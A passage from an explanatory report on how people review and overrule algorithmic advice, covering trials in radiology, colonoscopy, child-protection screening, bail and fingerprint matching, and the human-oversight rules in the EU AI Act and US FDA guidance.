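The steps helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who would rather avoid it, although the latter may most need prompting to think. In medicine, the benefit may depend on how tired clinicians are as well as on their temperament, but the experiment could not test that.

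Forcing steps, such as making people answer before they see the advice, can also lead them to reject good advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, note in their review of earlier work that some of these steps reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The veterinary radiologists who had to answer first followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones.

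### Another person's opinion beside the AI's

People using an AI might think harder if they see that someone else disagrees with it. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in three experiments in which online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All the workers saw an AI's answer for each review, and the AI was right about 15 of them. Some also saw the answer of another worker, who had judged the review without the AI.

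In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion came from another worker in a group that usually agreed with the AI. Seeing it made participants follow the AI less often, both when the AI was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model of the chance that a typical participant would follow the AI.

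| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| Second opinion agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| Second opinion disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

A second opinion that disagreed with the AI cut reliance on the AI by 24 points when the AI was wrong and by 20 points when it was right. The AI gave 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so if disagreement had been equally likely for both, the cut for wrong answers would have had to be three times the cut for right ones for disagreements to help overall. Disagreement was more likely when the AI was wrong, because a good second opinion disagrees mostly in those cases.

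Participants paid too little attention to the quality of the second opinion. One group saw answers from workers who had agreed with the AI on only 6 of the 20 reviews, so those workers can have been right on 11 at most, barely better than guessing. Their answers still reduced over-reliance more than answers from workers who usually agreed with the AI. Participants who saw these answers were also more confident in their own correct decisions than people with no second opinion.

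In the second experiment, with 516 people, some of the second opinions were described as coming from another AI. This made no clear difference. In two of the four groups that received a second opinion, accuracy was significantly lower than without one.

The third experiment had 336 participants, and those offered a second opinion had to click a button to see it. Among participants who used the button at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the other workers usually agreed with the AI. Having the option did not make people slower. The result is promising because the second expert would not have to review most cases. However, people who ask for help may be more careful to begin with, so Lu and colleagues had to compare them with similar participants in the control group instead of relying on random assignment alone.

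Much of this may not apply to experts. The median participant in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds. The 20 reviews came to almost 6,000 words, so most participants cannot have read them in full and must have relied on the advice on the screen. A radiologist who examines the image has independent evidence about which adviser is right. But the usefulness of a second human opinion still depends on the judgement of whoever settles the disagreement. The arbitrators in the London mammography study had such evidence and overruled the AI on most of the cancers it had flagged that were diagnosed later.

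### Colonoscopy before and after AI

People who use a tool every day might also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Unlike systems that wait for the doctor's opinion, AI for colonoscopy draws a box around a suspected growth on the live video, so the doctor has little chance to form an opinion first.

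Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. According to The Hospitalist, they compared the three months before and after its introduction. Only some of the later examinations used the AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains that this depended on the date of the examination, so doctors could not reserve the AI for difficult patients.

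The main comparison covered only colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 colonoscopies before the tool was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The ASCO Post reports that each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

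A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Changes in the patients' age or sex do not explain it either, because the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27 per cent in the raw figures and by 31 per cent after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Such a comparison can show that detection fell, but other things may have changed when the centres introduced AI. Patients in January may differ from patients in October in ways that age and sex do not capture. The centres may also have been busier, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they hurry.

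The examinations with AI give a reason to consider explanations other than loss of skill. Scimex, which carries a press release on the study, puts their detection rate at 25.3 per cent. That is higher than the 22.4 per cent without AI in the same months, consistent with the many trials in which AI raised detection, but lower than the 28.4 per cent that doctors achieved before they had any AI. If loss of skill were the whole explanation, it would have to outweigh the AI's help even while the AI was running. A change in the patients or the workload could lower the rates both with and without AI.

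The timing also fits poorly with a gradual loss of skill. If about half of the later examinations used AI, each doctor performed only about 35 with it during the study. That seems too few to erase skills learned over 2,000 examinations. A change in attention could happen much faster. The researchers, quoted in Scientific American, suggest that constant use can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. A doctor who expects a box to appear around each growth may search the screen less actively when the AI is off. Three months of results cannot show whether that habit fades or becomes permanent.

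If the fall is real, earlier trials may also have made AI look more helpful than it is to a doctor who has never used it. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, points out in the press release that doctors in those trials may already have become worse at the examinations without AI that were used for comparison.

A 2026 Norwegian study of 13 physicians found no clear change after AI. In a sample that small, one or two people can shift the average and a moderate fall could go unnoticed, so the study does not refute the Polish result. It does make the Polish figures harder to treat as a general rule.

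A stronger study would follow centres without AI over the same months. If detection fell there too, AI could not be the cause. Better still, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then have them all work without it. They could also show both groups the same recorded examinations to remove any difference between patients.

Mori told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for loss of skill. Regular sessions without AI may not be enough to prevent it, since the Polish doctors averaged about 34 unaided examinations each during the months when their detection rate was lower.

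## Child protection, bail and fingerprint decisions

A software fault in a child-protection risk-scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff wrong scores for some real families during the tool's first year and a half. Researchers could therefore study how staff responded to wrong advice without introducing errors themselves. Judges and fingerprint examiners also compare their own judgement with an algorithm's. Experts in all three fields seldom find out whether they decided correctly, so their mistakes are harder to count than missed cancers.

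### A risk score at the child-abuse hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but staff have discretion over others, such as neglect. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that discretionary cases made up 79 per cent of referrals in 2017.

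Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its original version used county records on welfare, criminal justice and health to predict each child's chance of being removed from home and chance of being referred again. It converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the family.

If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval. Screeners do not need approval to investigate a low-scoring family. Despite the label, investigation is only the default, and staff investigated 61 per cent of the flagged referrals between December 2016 and November 2018.

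In its current description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County presents the tool's score as the likelihood of harm within two years. The original model predicted removal from home, an official decision that measures harm only indirectly. A child could score highly partly because officials had often intervened in similar families.

### When the scores were wrong

The fault made some database queries return zeros for families that had records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with the right data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or close, but some were far too low or too high.

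| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Before the tool, would have had a flag | 58% |
| With the tool, should have had a flag | 71% |
| With the tool, had a flag on screen | 66% |
| With the tool, had a flag by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, right or too high | About 30% |

Staff responded to the tool by investigating more of the families it rated as high risk, while the overall share investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. But they investigated wrongly flagged families less often than flagged families in general, even though declining to investigate one meant asking a supervisor. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Staff investigated families that should have been flagged about equally often whatever score appeared, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

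Investigators' later decisions suggest the staff were right to do so. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Screeners could open the records that the software had misread, an advantage that the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment did not have. The fault therefore tested only whether people notice that a tool is using incorrect facts, not whether they can recognise a bad forecast made from correct facts, which is probably much harder.

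The recalculated scores also have a weakness, because some of the data changed as cases developed, for example when staff identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Investigations could have led to such changes and so raised some of the recalculated scores, making the original scores look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

They also cite a study of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too low for violent offences. Hotline staff, by contrast, were better at catching scores that were too low, so people may be more likely to correct the errors they are more afraid of making.

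The screeners had also learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the tool. An agency with high staff turnover could gradually lose the people most able to notice a fault, including the likely dissenters whom De-Arteaga's later method would be used to find.

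### Whether children were safer

Researchers could not tell from the fault whether children were better off with the tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of removal to foster care. The teams looked up the score in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

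The study measured outcomes from hospital records, so they did not depend on the agency's view of the family. Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. Access to the tool led teams to investigate more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthier.

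Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than they would have without the tool. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to pay more attention to things it did not measure, such as family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the score may have saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, leaving them more time for the current allegation.

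This is stronger evidence of benefit than most second-opinion systems have. But a benefit that comes from better team discussion might be smaller for a screener working alone. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the tool would do better than the tool alone, but no group in the trial followed the tool automatically. They describe a trial of a similar tool at another agency, which was too small to show whether children fared better, partly because COVID-19 disrupted it.

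*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores and ignored those in the middle of the range. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and did not account for context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score.

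This might count as under-reliance in a diagnostic study, but a caseworker has to consider more than a child's risk of removal. An investigation might help a lower-risk family whose circumstances have just changed more than a high-risk family that another worker visited last week.

### A trial at bail hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

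Kosuke Imai of Harvard and his colleagues ran a trial in which the judge saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial covered only one judge.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
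| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Share of disagreements where the PSA was harsher | 69% | 70% |

The judge agreed with the PSA more often after seeing it, but required cash bail about as often as before. Seeing the recommendations therefore seems to have led the judge to require cash bail from some people who would otherwise have avoided it, and to drop the requirement for a similar number. These changes helped only if the judge made them for the right people.

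### The outcomes nobody sees

A judge's mistake is visible when someone released on a signature bond misses court, but not when the judge detains someone who would have come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also applies to cash bail, because the behaviour of people who pay and go home does not show how they would have behaved without money at stake. A judge who required cash bail from everyone would therefore appear never to have wrongly released anyone on a signature bond.

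Random assignment partly solves it. Both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Any increase in the number of well-behaved people who get a signature bond must therefore mean an equal fall in the number who needlessly get cash bail. Suppose a trial produced these results:

| Per 1,000 people | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 600 | 610 |
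| Signature bond, missed court or reoffended | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved well | Unknown | 10 fewer than without the PSA |

The PSA would have prevented 20 mistakes, 10 of each kind, even though the total number of mistakes remains unknown. Written as an equation, with FP for needless cash bail and TN for people who behaved well on a signature bond:

FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with)

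In the journal version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025, the right-hand side is reversed, although the theorem that follows has the correct sign. The method assumes that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that seeing the PSA in one case does not influence the judge in the next. With a single judge, the second assumption could fail if the judge learned what the tool tended to flag.

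### What the judge and the tool got right

In the trial, showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong about whether a defendant would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The judge also did not become reliably better at knowing when to overrule the PSA.

No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how the PSA would have compared with the judge. Even so, the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions. For new violent crime, it would also have made significantly more total mistakes. Replacing the judge with an LLM also gave worse results.

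Those totals weight needless cash bail as heavily as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Only about 5 per cent of the people in the trial had a new violent crime recorded, so never requiring cash bail might have scored better on this measure than both the judge and the PSA. Someone who thinks a violent crime is far worse than needless cash bail would need to weight the two errors differently. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, similarly concluded that the PSA's recommendations might be too severe unless a jurisdiction regards missed court dates and new crimes as very serious.

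Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in judicial decisions, is no more encouraging. It concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges may also use them unevenly. A study of Kentucky bail decisions, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

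*Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, and handles the missing outcomes differently. Its researchers had all the information available to judges, including the affidavits setting out the grounds for arrest. They assume that these records contain everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. This lets them estimate how well the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone would do, instead of only the differences between them. The assumption would fail if judges also reacted to something the files don't record, such as how a person behaved in court.

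### From a database search to a fingerprint match

Fingerprint examiners often see the software's output before forming any opinion of their own. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a print from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. Examiners then follow four steps, known as ACE-V:

1. **Analysis.** The examiner studies the crime-scene print and decides whether it is clear enough to use.
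2. **Comparison.** The examiner looks at it side by side with a candidate's print.
3. **Evaluation.** The examiner decides that the prints match, that they do not, or that the evidence is inconclusive.
4. **Verification.** A second examiner checks the conclusion.

A larger fingerprint database is more likely to contain the true source of a crime-scene print, but also more likely to contain similar prints from other people. Suppose one print in 10 million resembles the crime-scene print closely enough to mislead an examiner. If detectives have a single suspect from other evidence, the risk of a misleading resemblance is tiny. But a search of 100 million prints would find about 10 such prints and put them near the top of the list. The examiner then has to distinguish the true source from these similar prints, and the true source may not be in the database.

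### The Mayfield case

After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, the FBI searched its database for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was among the candidates. An FBI examiner wrongly matched the print to him, and two colleagues agreed. *A Biased Opinion*, an article on fingerprint evidence, notes that Mayfield spent two weeks in custody.

The second examiner knew that the first had declared a match, so his opinion was not independent. Neither is the opinion of an LLM that has read the clinician's diagnosis.

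FBI officials blamed the error on the poor quality of the original print, according to a report carried by OODA Loop (2004). But a poor print is a reason to call a comparison inconclusive rather than declare a match. The same report said that the Spanish authorities had warned American investigators early on that the prints did not match. A second opinion is supposed to reveal this kind of disagreement, but the warning did not stop the arrest.

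The Justice Department's inspector general examined the case in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). He found that the examiners had overlooked "important differences" between the prints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006). An outside panel had already reviewed the error for the FBI, and the inspector general's office lists failure to follow the ACE-V steps properly among the main causes the panel identified.

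### Blind verification

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. But if a laboratory sends only declared matches for verification, the second examiner can guess the first conclusion from receiving the case. The FBI Laboratory therefore announced that it would include non-matching pairs of prints as decoys, so that verifiers could not assume that every pair was a match. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General expected the laboratory's changes to help prevent mistakes like those in the Mayfield case, but found that some of the changes did not fully address the problems in that case.

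*Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* gives some experimental support for hiding a colleague's opinion. Examiners who knew that a colleague had called a print unsuitable for comparison were more likely to call it unsuitable themselves, but knowing that a colleague had called it suitable had no such effect. The study tested only judgments of whether a print was usable, so it does not show how strongly a declared match influences the next examiner.

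The software's ranking can still mislead a blind verifier if both examiners see the same list. Itiel Dror and colleagues tested the effect of the ranking on 23 examiners by inserting 3,680 AFIS lists into their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, and the researchers varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. False matches were more likely near the top of the list, and examiners sometimes made them even when the matching print appeared further down.

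Most true matches appear near the top of the list, so it is reasonable for examiners to pay more attention to those candidates. But the rank shows only how similar the software found the prints, and examiners are supposed to judge similarity independently. A laboratory could shuffle the list and hide the scores, though examiners would then have to study every candidate with equal care. For verification, it could give the second examiner the two prints without the list. Requiring two people to check a match achieves much less if the second person sees the first one's answer and the same ranking.

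### Who finds out about mistakes

| Decision | Mistakes that can come to light | Mistakes that usually stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline screening | Investigating a family that needed no help | Leaving a child whose abuse nobody reports again |
| Bail | A signature bond for someone who then misses court | Cash bail for someone who would have returned anyway |
| Fingerprints | A false match that other evidence disproves | A false match that nobody challenges, or a missed match |

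One-sided feedback can mislead experts. Judges who hear about people they released but never about people they needlessly detained have a reason to become stricter, even if they are already too strict. Hotline screeners may have the opposite problem, because a screener who closes a report may never hear about a later one on the same child. Grimon and Mills calculate from Californian records that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

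Agencies can recover some of this information. A child-protection agency can link its decisions to hospital records, which also cover children it did not investigate. Courts can measure a tool's effect on mistakes by randomising whether judges see its output, but judges would not learn from this which individual decisions were wrong.

Fingerprint laboratories can make test cases with known answers by collecting prints from volunteers. They can then mix these prints into ordinary work and tell each examiner the result. Courts cannot make such test cases for bail, because they see how a defendant behaves only under the decision they made. Dror's team put known matches into examiners' casework, and so could count errors that the examiners would otherwise never have discovered.

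## Legal liability and rules on human review

In a lawsuit, a tool's stored output can make a radiologist's mistake look worse. If software flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist dismissed the flag, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the warning. Nobody is likely to sue over the false alarms that the radiologist rightly dismissed. A radiologist who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to act on flags they believe to be false.

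### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, most of them at Brown University, tested how potential jurors judge disagreements between radiologists and AI. They gave 1,334 American adults one of two invented cases, in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants answered only one question, whether the radiologist had met their duty of care (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Answering no counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results.

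| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, participants judged the radiologist significantly more harshly for contradicting a correct AI. They were not significantly more lenient when an AI had made the same mistake, unless they also learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it found nothing abnormal. Learning the error rates made a large difference in the brain-bleed case, but the smaller changes in the cancer case could be due to chance.

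In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people see AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50 per cent figure better than the 1 per cent figure, which makes the AI sound very reliable. Participants may have reasoned that if such a good tool missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see.

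A mediocre AI tool can have a high proportion of false alarms but a low proportion of wrong all-clears. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 10 of those and 10 normal scans. Half of its alarms are false and only about 1 per cent of its 980 all-clears are wrong, but it has missed half the bleeds. A lawyer who quotes only one of these rates could easily mislead a jury.

Following AI advice may carry less legal risk than doctors fear. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes earlier experiments in which Tobia and colleagues found potential jurors "surprisingly favorable" to the use of AI in precision medicine, where doctors tailor treatment to the individual. If rejecting AI advice is legally riskier than accepting it, liability encourages over-reliance.

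### Reading the scan twice

A radiologist could also reduce the risk of liability by showing that they had examined the scan carefully. Bernstein, Bruno, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 282 adults. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor orders a CT scan to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding worse. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient is given t-PA, which leads to irreversible brain damage.

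In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with its output, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

| Radiologist's procedure | Participants | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, with the AI's output | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| One reading without the AI, then one with it | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

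The gap is 22 percentage points (plausible range about 11 to 33). One sentence in AJMC's article reverses the result, but the counts make the direction clear. The lower figure is close to the 56.3 per cent for the earlier brain-bleed case without AI, so reading twice seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for contradicting the AI.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. Deference is an odd explanation, because the radiologist contradicted the machine in both versions. Participants may have thought that one reading was careless. The versions also differed in both the number of readings and whether the first was unaided. A third version, with two readings that both included the AI's output, would have shown which difference mattered.

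Bernstein told AJMC, in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that reading twice takes longer and that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. The extra time may be small, judging by the veterinary radiologists who answered first. But the Stanford-led trial suggested that the procedure that looks best to jurors is not necessarily the most accurate.

### What mock jurors cannot show about courts

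Participants in these experiments read a short description and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and opposing lawyers, may see the scan, and discuss the case together. They must also decide whether the mistake caused the injury and how much the patient should receive. Many claims are settled or dropped before a jury hears them.

The percentages also describe individual participants' views, not jury verdicts. If courts drew 12-person juries at random from people like these participants, most jurors would initially favour the patient on about 94 per cent of juries after one reading and 47 per cent after two. Discussion could then widen or narrow that gap. Bernstein and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that a disagreement with AI affects how people see a radiologist, but they are not a basis for predicting how many lawsuits a hospital would lose. The 2026 experiment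 also did not test whether reading twice helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

### Blame on the hospital

Patients can blame the hospital as well as the doctor. In two studies reported in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues found that participants held the hospital more responsible for an injury when AI had been involved than when only a human physician had. Participants also said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

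The University of Cambridge, where Choi and Kim work, says the findings highlight the importance of "visible and meaningful physician oversight". A hospital could make oversight visible without making it meaningful, for example by adding a physician's signature to every AI report. The signature may also shift blame from the hospital to the physician. As with the mock jurors, people may respond differently to a real injury than they say they would to an imagined one.

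### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in medicine and public services. Under Article 14, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
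- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". They concern what reviewers are able to do, and Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review. It also does not require reviewers to form their own opinion first, or to call in a second person when they disagree with the system, as Kempt and Nagel's rule would. Awareness of automation bias may do little by itself, as Qazi's trial with trained physicians suggests.

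Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes systems that recognise faces from cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although wrong matches can do some of their worst damage in those areas.

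Article 14 does not spell out whether "separately" means that the second officer must check a face without knowing the first officer's answer. If the second officer may know it, the rule could allow a mistake like the FBI's in the Mayfield case. Reading the word to require blind verification would be safer.

The required records have a similar gap. For these biometric systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires logs of when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. It does not list each verifier's conclusion or who answered first. For other high-risk systems, the logs must help detect risks and monitor the system's operation, but Article 12 does not specifically require them to show who reviewed or overruled an output.

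None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Another law firm, CMS, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

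LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's annex, which would have made compliance easier for manufacturers. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes from the May 2026 political agreement that AI medical devices remain subject to the high-risk rules.

### Reviewable software in the United States

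In the United States, a clinician's ability to review an output helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
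3. It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads mammograms, CT scans or colonoscopy video fails the first condition, even if it gives a good explanation for its output. An LLM that checks a clinician's notes could meet all four conditions. The fourth is the hardest for an LLM to meet because the reasons it writes may not show how it reached its answer.

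The FDA's 2022 guidance kept software for time-critical decisions under regulation, partly because clinicians in a hurry are more prone to automation bias. It also expected exempt software to offer several options rather than one. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this expectation, saying it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes it easier to sell tools that give clinicians one answer to accept or reject. The exemption depends on whether clinicians could check the basis of the advice, but busy clinicians may not check it.

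### Whether a required review is a real check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the AI Act, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a hospital has appointed a reviewer, trained them and given them an override button, but not whether the reviewer catches mistakes. The radiologist who spent about three seconds on each flagged chest X-ray would satisfy a rule that only required a human to look at each image.

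An auditor could use a record of disagreements between the reviewer and the tool to check whether the review catches errors. Suppose the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer overrules it 20 times. Even if all 20 overrides were right, 30 errors got through. An auditor who knows the tool's error rate can work this out without knowing which cases were wrong. More overrides would not prove that the review was good, though, because the reviewer might be rejecting correct outputs.

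To measure what share of a tool's errors its reviewers catch, a hospital needs cases with known answers. Estimating that share to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 errors, or 2,000 ordinary cases if the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The hospital could use fewer cases by planting errors, as fingerprint laboratories can, but it would have to remove them before they affected patients and keep them rare enough that reviewers did not become unusually suspicious.

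The record should contain the reviewer's first opinion, the tool's output, the final decision, who made it and how long they took. Clinicians may resist keeping such a record because it would give a patient's lawyer proof that the AI had been right. Bernstein's second experiment suggests the record could also protect clinicians by proving they had examined the scan independently.

### Who answers for overruling the tool

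There is a good case for requiring human review. Human reviewers removed most of the AI's false alarms in breast screening, and hotline staff in Allegheny County noticed risk scores based on missing data. Patients also need someone who can answer for the decision. Without a legal duty, a hospital under pressure to save money might drop human review even where it prevents harm.

The argument against this duty is that it can make one person responsible for failures they had little power to prevent. A vendor or hospital usually chooses the operating point, and the hospital decides how many cases each reviewer must review. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that oversight depends on the reviewer having enough AI literacy, training and authority, and that how closely they followed instructions will matter if the system causes harm. A reviewer who had ten seconds per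 case could then be blamed for an error that resulted from a staffing decision.

*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on Britain and Ireland, observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* notes that responsibility is hard to assign when several people contribute to a diagnosis. In such cases, the clinician who made the last decision is the easiest to identify.

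Hindsight worsens the legal position of reviewers who overrule an AI. If the London mammography study had been live screening, any woman with cancer whom the arbitrators cleared against the AI's advice could have cited its flag, even if it marked the wrong place. Far more women would have been rightly cleared and spared a needless recall, but they would probably never have known.

A fairer rule would judge reviewers on whether they examined the case properly with the information and time they had. It would hold the hospital responsible for workload and procedure, and the vendor for software defects and misleading claims about accuracy. Review would still be mandatory, but a hospital could not meet its duty just by putting a clinician's name on the result.
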